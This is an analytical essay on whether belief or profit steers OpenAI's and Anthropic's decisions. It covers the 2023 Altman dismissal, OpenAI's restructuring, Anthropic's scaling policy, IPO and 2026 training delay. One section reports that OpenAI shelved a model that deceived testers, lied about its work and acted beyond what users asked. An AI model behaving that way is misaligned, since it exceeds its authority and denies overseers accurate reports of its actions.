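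Two books from 2025 give different accounts of the role of belief. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI based on interviews with about 260 people, compares AI companies to colonial empires because they take other people's data, labour and resources. Hao thinks OpenAI's mission may have begun as sincere idealism but became a way to attract talent and capital and to dismiss objections. She also argues that a few powerful people chose to build AI by making models ever larger, and that this path was not inevitable. Her account supports the view that the race would have gone differently with other people in charge. It also suggests that the founders' beliefs explain OpenAI's start better than its later growth.

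In *More Everything Forever*, the science journalist Adam Becker examines ideas ranging from Kurzweil's Singularity to longtermism and the settlement of space. He argues that many of them are scientifically implausible, and that they appeal to billionaires because they reduce every problem to one that technology can solve, justify endless growth and promise an escape from death. He is closer to Torres in treating these ideas as a connected and influential outlook. But if the ideas appeal to billionaires partly because they are good for business, belief and profit are not independent causes. An investor may more readily accept an argument about the future if it supports an investment they already wanted to make.

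Neither book focuses on when the race would have begun without these people, and the emails can't show that either. But the emails make it difficult to accept Torres's strongest claim about the companies' origins, that they exist "almost entirely" because of utopian ideologies. In these private messages, OpenAI's founders wrote more about beating Google than about utopia. The 2023 version of the claim, which called the ideologies "a central reason", is much better supported for Anthropic and OpenAI, but only if the ideology is mostly a fear of existential risk and an early expectation of AGI. For DeepMind, the evidence is strongest for Legg and the company's first funders.

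## Whether shared beliefs steer company decisions

Most decisions at an AI company can't tell us whether its leaders are acting on their beliefs or seeking profit, because both motives would lead to the same choice. A longtermist and someone who cared only about profit would each hire the best engineers and buy the fastest chips. It is easier to test whether beliefs steer a company by looking at decisions where the two motives seemed to conflict, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made several of these.

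The test also needs a definite prediction of what believers would do. Fear of extinction is a reason to slow down, while hope for a posthuman future can be a reason to hurry. If critics count both slowing down and hurrying as signs of ideology, every decision confirms their theory. The founders' records support the fear much better than the hope, so the predictions here assume a leader who thinks AGI could kill everyone and would give up money to prevent it.

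### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman as chief executive. The board controlled the whole company and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. Its members were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. All but Altman and Brockman voted for the dismissal.

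Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board after Karnofsky left it. McCauley was a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. D'Angelo had no public role in the movement, and Sutskever feared AGI but did not belong to the movement. The majority depended on the two women's votes, but those votes were not enough on their own.

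OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Directors who wanted to make money would therefore keep the chief executive, but those afraid of AGI would remove him if they thought he was reckless, even if the company lost much of its value.

The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner gave more detail on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also said he had tried to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written the other directors a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of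 "a consistent pattern of lying".

These are mostly complaints about honesty, and the directors of any company might dismiss someone for the same reasons. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's next board concluded in 2024 that trust had broken down, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not been the cause. But worries about honesty and safety are hard to separate, because a director who thinks the product could end the world has more reason than most to insist on hearing the truth about it.

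The directors' next actions fit the ideological explanation better. According to Sutskever's testimony, they discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, and Toner told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission, which few directors of an $86 billion company would say. But her statement roughly followed OpenAI's charter, which put humanity ahead of the company and promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to AGI. Toner also held no shares, so she was not giving up a fortune of her own.

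The employees did have shares. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned as chief executive five days after he was dismissed. Of the four who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

The letter doesn't prove that the staff cared only about the share sale. Many liked Altman, the board had explained itself badly, and being one of the few not to sign took courage. But if fear of extinction had governed OpenAI's workforce, more than a few dozen employees should have been willing to wait for a board acting in the name of the mission to give its reasons. The board had full legal control of the company, but its decision lasted less than a week.

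Torres could reply that Altman is also a TESCREAList, so believers would have won either way. But if both sides held these beliefs, the beliefs did not determine which side won, and Altman had the money and the staff on his side.

### OpenAI lifts the limits on profit

The for-profit arm that OpenAI created in 2019 is a good example of belief shaping a company's structure. It capped what investors could earn, at 100 times their money for the first investors. Someone who invested $10 million at that stage could receive at most $1 billion, and the non-profit would own everything above the limit. The arrangement makes sense only to people who think that a company might become almost unimaginably rich and that its owners should not keep all of the proceeds.

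A leader who still held that belief would keep both the limit and the non-profit's control, while one who wanted capital would drop them, because investors dislike limits on their returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a social purpose against its shareholders' interests. Investors would receive ordinary shares with no limit on returns, and the non-profit would receive shares but lose control. Investors had pressed for the change. Those in a $6.6 billion round in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years, and SoftBank could cut its 2025 investment if OpenAI did not convert by the end of that year.

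Former employees, academics and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to block the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. The restructuring, completed that October, removed the limit on returns and left the renamed OpenAI Foundation with about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft with about 27 per cent. The foundation appoints the company's directors, though at first the two boards had nearly the same members.

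OpenAI argued that its mission required this, since AGI would cost far more to build than anyone had imagined in 2015. That may be true, but the same argument would justify almost any concession to investors. The company gave up the limit because investors wanted it gone, and kept the non-profit in control because two attorneys general insisted. This clearly supports the commercial explanation.

### Anthropic builds what it calls dangerous

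Anthropic's leaders have warned about AI more insistently than their rivals while building some of the most capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sees no contradiction in this because he thinks the size of the danger depends on who builds AI and how. He argues that a careful company can publish its safety methods, attract the best staff and shame its competitors into copying it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells new employees to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

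He also concedes a problem. The strategy works best for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

A commenter on LessWrong put numbers on the reasoning, under a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Suppose that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if somebody else does. Then it looks like a mistake for Anthropic to stop alone. But the commenter's figures leave out Amodei's problem. Let *p* be the chance that Anthropic gets there first, and let *s* be the number of percentage points by which its presence in the race worsens everyone's odds. If Anthropic competes, the chance that things go well is

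80*p* + 60(1 − *p*) − *s* = 60 + 20*p* − *s* per cent,

compared with 60 per cent if it stays out. With a one in four chance of winning, competing adds five points and subtracts *s*. Anthropic should compete if it makes the race less than five points more dangerous, and stay out if it makes it more so. Amodei would add that its good example raises the 60 per cent as well.

Nobody knows any of these numbers, and the people at Anthropic who estimate them have grown rich from one of the possible answers. The calculation also doesn't require any belief distinctive to the TESCREAL bundle, since a difference of five percentage points matters enormously to people alive today. It depends mainly on the premise that Anthropic is safer than its rivals, and founders of all kinds of companies believe the same about their own.

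Fear and profit are therefore both reasons to build the models, so the decision to compete is very weak evidence of which one motivates a company. Anthropic's rules for itself are better evidence. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set danger levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle germs. The company promised to stop training more powerful models if the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time.

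In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. That same month it narrowed its security standard, which no longer covered theft of the model by some insiders. In February 2026 it replaced its promise to stop training, even if competitors continued, with a promise to publish regular reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that stopping alone would help nobody.

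Anthropic broke its promise by loosening a rule once it became expensive, but this is weak evidence of ideology. A leader who sincerely feared a reckless rival might do the same, for the reason Kaplan gave, but so would a company driven by money, and staying in the race has been extremely good for Anthropic's business.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and there are real examples. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly to avoid setting off a race, and ChatGPT took the market that November. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The first decision fits a fear of AGI. The second was also costly, but civil-liberties lawyers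 with no beliefs about the Singularity would have made it too.

### The votes and the fortune

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its prospectus gave ordinary investors very little say. The company would have five classes of common stock, with only one for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, in *Fortune*). The seven co-founders belong to Founder LLC, which owns a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). They keep this control until fewer than three of them have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days.

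The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, has the power to choose most of Anthropic's board. Its trustees are not allowed to hold company stock directly. The arrangement has no end date, although it can be amended. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without losing their votes.

The Anthropic founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes is weak evidence about their beliefs. Leaders who feared AGI would want that control so investors couldn't force them to release a dangerous model, but so would leaders who merely liked running a valuable company. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people who said the aim was to insulate the founders from shareholder pressure, which is consistent with either motive. Zuckerberg also controls Meta through special shares, and he has never taken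 worries about extinction very seriously.

The trust is harder to explain by self-interest, because it lets people without shares appoint directors who oversee the founders. But it isn't unique. The family that controls *The New York Times* has long elected most of the company's directors through a special class of stock, to protect the newspaper from owners who might care less about journalism. People can build such a structure around a belief without being ideologically captured. The family, for example, could still admit that a story was wrong.

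Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but also concentrates authority in a few people whose judgements may shape Claude for years. OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that a board needs employees and money as well as legal powers. The trust's appointees would also have difficulty keeping both if they tried to remove a popular founder.

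The pledge is a larger sacrifice than the votes, at least on paper, though a founder with a stake worth $20 billion would still keep $4 billion. Giving on this scale fits effective altruism, but Warren Buffett has promised to give away nearly everything without being an effective altruist. The recipients will be more informative than the percentage. Longtermism will be a good explanation if most of the money goes to research on existential risk or to preparing for digital minds, whereas giving mostly to vaccines would be more in line with Amodei's 2010 donation to VillageReach.

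### The slowdowns of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them.

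OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that test results can stop a release at the company, but it shows little about why. A leader who feared losing control of AI would hold back a model that lied and cheated, and so would a sensible software company. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that the model's main selling point was handling tasks without human help, and few businesses would pay for an unsupervised assistant that lies about its work. OpenAI also still had a new flagship to sell, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and it brought out GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

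Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when most chief executives would avoid telling investors that the next product will be late.

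Another commenter on the same post asked whether this was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and had other uses for its computers anyway. A reply argued that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Neither commenter had inside information, but Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how it used its computers during the six weeks.

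Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much the six-week delay to the pretraining run improves safety. In a model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6 per cent of its length, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the run can use better methods when it starts.

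If six weeks without pretraining hardly delays Anthropic's progress, it should also do little damage to Anthropic's position, which makes the sacrifice less impressive than Amodei's comparison with a race of a few months suggests. Anthropic could still lose customers in the short run if a competitor released a better model in the spring.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The delays are meant to slow a loop in which AI improves AI, which already seems to be under way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

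The waiting periods would do more than the training delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September of gaining "an extra year or two", and 126 days is about a third of a year.

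Together these measures suggest that the company takes the danger seriously but is unwilling to lose the race over it. It would have stopped for longer if it were acting only out of fear, and a company interested only in profit would have spent the six weeks on training and found a cheaper way to advertise its sense of responsibility.

### David Sacks and regulatory capture

Sacks explains the companies' warnings more simply as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit, often to keep out competitors. He calls Amodei's plan an obvious case, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", he wrote, and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

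The economics is sound. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million could not pay at all. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shares Sacks's worry about who writes the rules. Noah thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

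How well the charge fits depends on which companies the rules would cover. Amodei's proposals are for frontier developers. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a Californian law that reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which makes it unlikely to crush start-ups. The waiting period would most hurt whichever company had the best model, since that company has the most to gain from using it. But it would also stop a close rival from overtaking that company by moving faster, so the leading companies might welcome it as a limit on competition among themselves.

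Sacks also asked in September why the companies needed Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). Part of the answer is that competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back products, and a company that stops alone may only lose customers to competitors. But a company can always slow down a little on its own, and Anthropic said it had done so eleven weeks after Sacks asked.

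Most of Sacks's case concerns motive. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports his suggestion that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose departure set off the September debate, was "orchestrated". If the companies did plan all this to win favourable laws, they have gained little. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws, only a voluntary accord that the companies had signed at the White House. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his call for regulation was received coolly outside Anthropic.

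Sacks argues that AI leaders' talk of catastrophe hides a commercial plan, while Torres argues that their business serves a vision they really believe in. Altman's record partly supports each account. He told the Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license powerful AI, but told it in 2025 that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". VandeHei and Allen report that on 30 November 2026 he and Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. If Altman had been following a steady ideology, he would not have given the 2025 answer, and if he had wanted to keep out start-ups, he would have welcomed licensing throughout. The political mood in Washington changed between 2023 and 2025, and the models became much more powerful between 2025 and 2026. Those two developments explain his changes of position better than either theory does.

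| Decision | What fear of AGI predicts | What profit and competition predict | What happened | How well the case separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board and Altman, 2023 | Remove a leader the board can't trust, whatever the cost | Keep him | The board removed him; he returned in five days | Fairly well: fear may partly explain the removal, but money and loyalty explain the return |
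| OpenAI's structure, 2024–25 | Keep the limit on returns and the non-profit's control | End both | The limit went; control stayed under legal pressure | Well, in favour of profit |
| Anthropic's models and scaling policy | Compete only if that lowers the danger; keep the promise to stop | Compete; drop the promise when it becomes costly | Anthropic competed and dropped the promise | Poorly: fear of a worse rival predicts the same |
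| Anthropic's flotation, 2026 | Shield decisions from investors; give wealth away | Keep control and wealth | Founders kept control, left most board seats to a trust and pledged 80% of their equity | Poorly for the votes, better for the trust and the pledge |
| OpenAI's cancelled model, 2026 | Hold it back | Hold back a product that disobeys customers | OpenAI held it back and released a successor within weeks | Hardly at all |
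| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Stop for longer | Don't stop | A delay of at least six weeks while research continued | Fairly well: some sincere fear, within commercial limits |

### One vision behind racing and caution

Critics of the TESCREAL bundle would object to the table because they think racing and caution serve the same vision. In their view, companies race because AGI would bring about utopia, and they talk about safety because a misaligned AI would ruin it. Wallens asks why, if extinction is imminent, the companies refuse to shut their systems down entirely, and points out that calling for oversight is not the same as dismantling anything. Until 2025, Maréchal found it hard to accept that people base decisions about trillions of dollars on such beliefs, but now thinks they do.

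Unlike Sacks's reading, this one explains why the same people would both build AI and worry about it. But it explains too much. If it predicts both that a company will release a model and that it will withhold one, neither event is evidence for it. The critics need to say what a company steered by this vision would *not* do.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom accepted a delay of ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. At that rate, a ten-year pause is justified if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Someone who counts only people alive today should be far less patient. About 60 million people die each year, so if AGI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a ten-year pause would result in 600 million deaths. That is 7.5 per cent of the world's population, so the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by 7.5 percentage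 points to be justified.

Longtermists who followed Bostrom should therefore be the most willing to wait, but Anthropic has waited only six weeks. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because the benefits are so great. A longtermist could give the first reason, since a permanent AI dictatorship would also be an existential catastrophe. The second is the reasoning of someone who wants cures for people who are ill now. The companies' haste is therefore evidence that longtermism doesn't steer them, though it is compatible with a transhumanist's wish to live long enough to benefit.

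Companies without believers, such as Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek, are also trying to build very general and very capable systems. If the beliefs drove the race, these companies should behave differently from OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps by building narrower products or by giving up when costs rise. Microsoft's head of AI, Suleyman, has even joined the calls for regulation, saying that "there is no path forward without regulation", according to VandeHei and Allen. He co-founded DeepMind, though, so Torres might count him as a believer too. The beliefs seem to affect how companies talk about danger and arrange their boards more than whether they build such systems.

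The critics' reading would be much less plausible if a company with roots in the movements permanently gave up general systems and made only tools with a defined purpose, even though it could still have made money from AGI. If such a company kept building AGI after it stopped looking profitable, that would strongly support their reading, but investors have been so generous that no company has yet faced that choice.

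### Do the leaders change course?

Leaders are captured by a set of beliefs, rather than just strongly convinced of it, only if they also resist correction. The record on whether they do is mixed and depends on who is correcting them.

AI companies have responded to evidence about their own models. OpenAI cancelled a release because of test results, and Anthropic tightened its safeguards in 2025 when it could not rule out a biological danger. The companies have also responded to their staff. In July 2026, the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed, asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By the end of November, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all backed limits of some kind. Some employees want more. VandeHei and Allen report that many at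 OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

Outsiders have had less success unless they had legal power. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI keep its non-profit in charge. Gebru and Torres have asked since 2023 for systems with a defined purpose, but frontier developers have moved steadily towards general-purpose ones. Even sympathetic outsiders have limited influence. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time for a deal with China, and doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe. Amodei disagrees, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he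 argues for it.

The leaders have changed their timetables, safeguards and company structures, but not their goal of building machines that surpass people. This is not necessarily dogmatic, because AI has advanced about as quickly as they expected, which gives them little reason to doubt that the goal is achievable. The evidence from 2026 gives them more reason to doubt that it is safe, since some colleagues want to stop and some models deceive their testers. A captured leader would treat each of these as another reason for the careful company to stay in front, but so would a leader who had weighed the evidence and still thought that a worse company would otherwise take the lead.

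Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He does not say what would convince him. He could make the promise testable by naming in advance a result that would make the company stop, as Anthropic's scaling policy did until February 2026.
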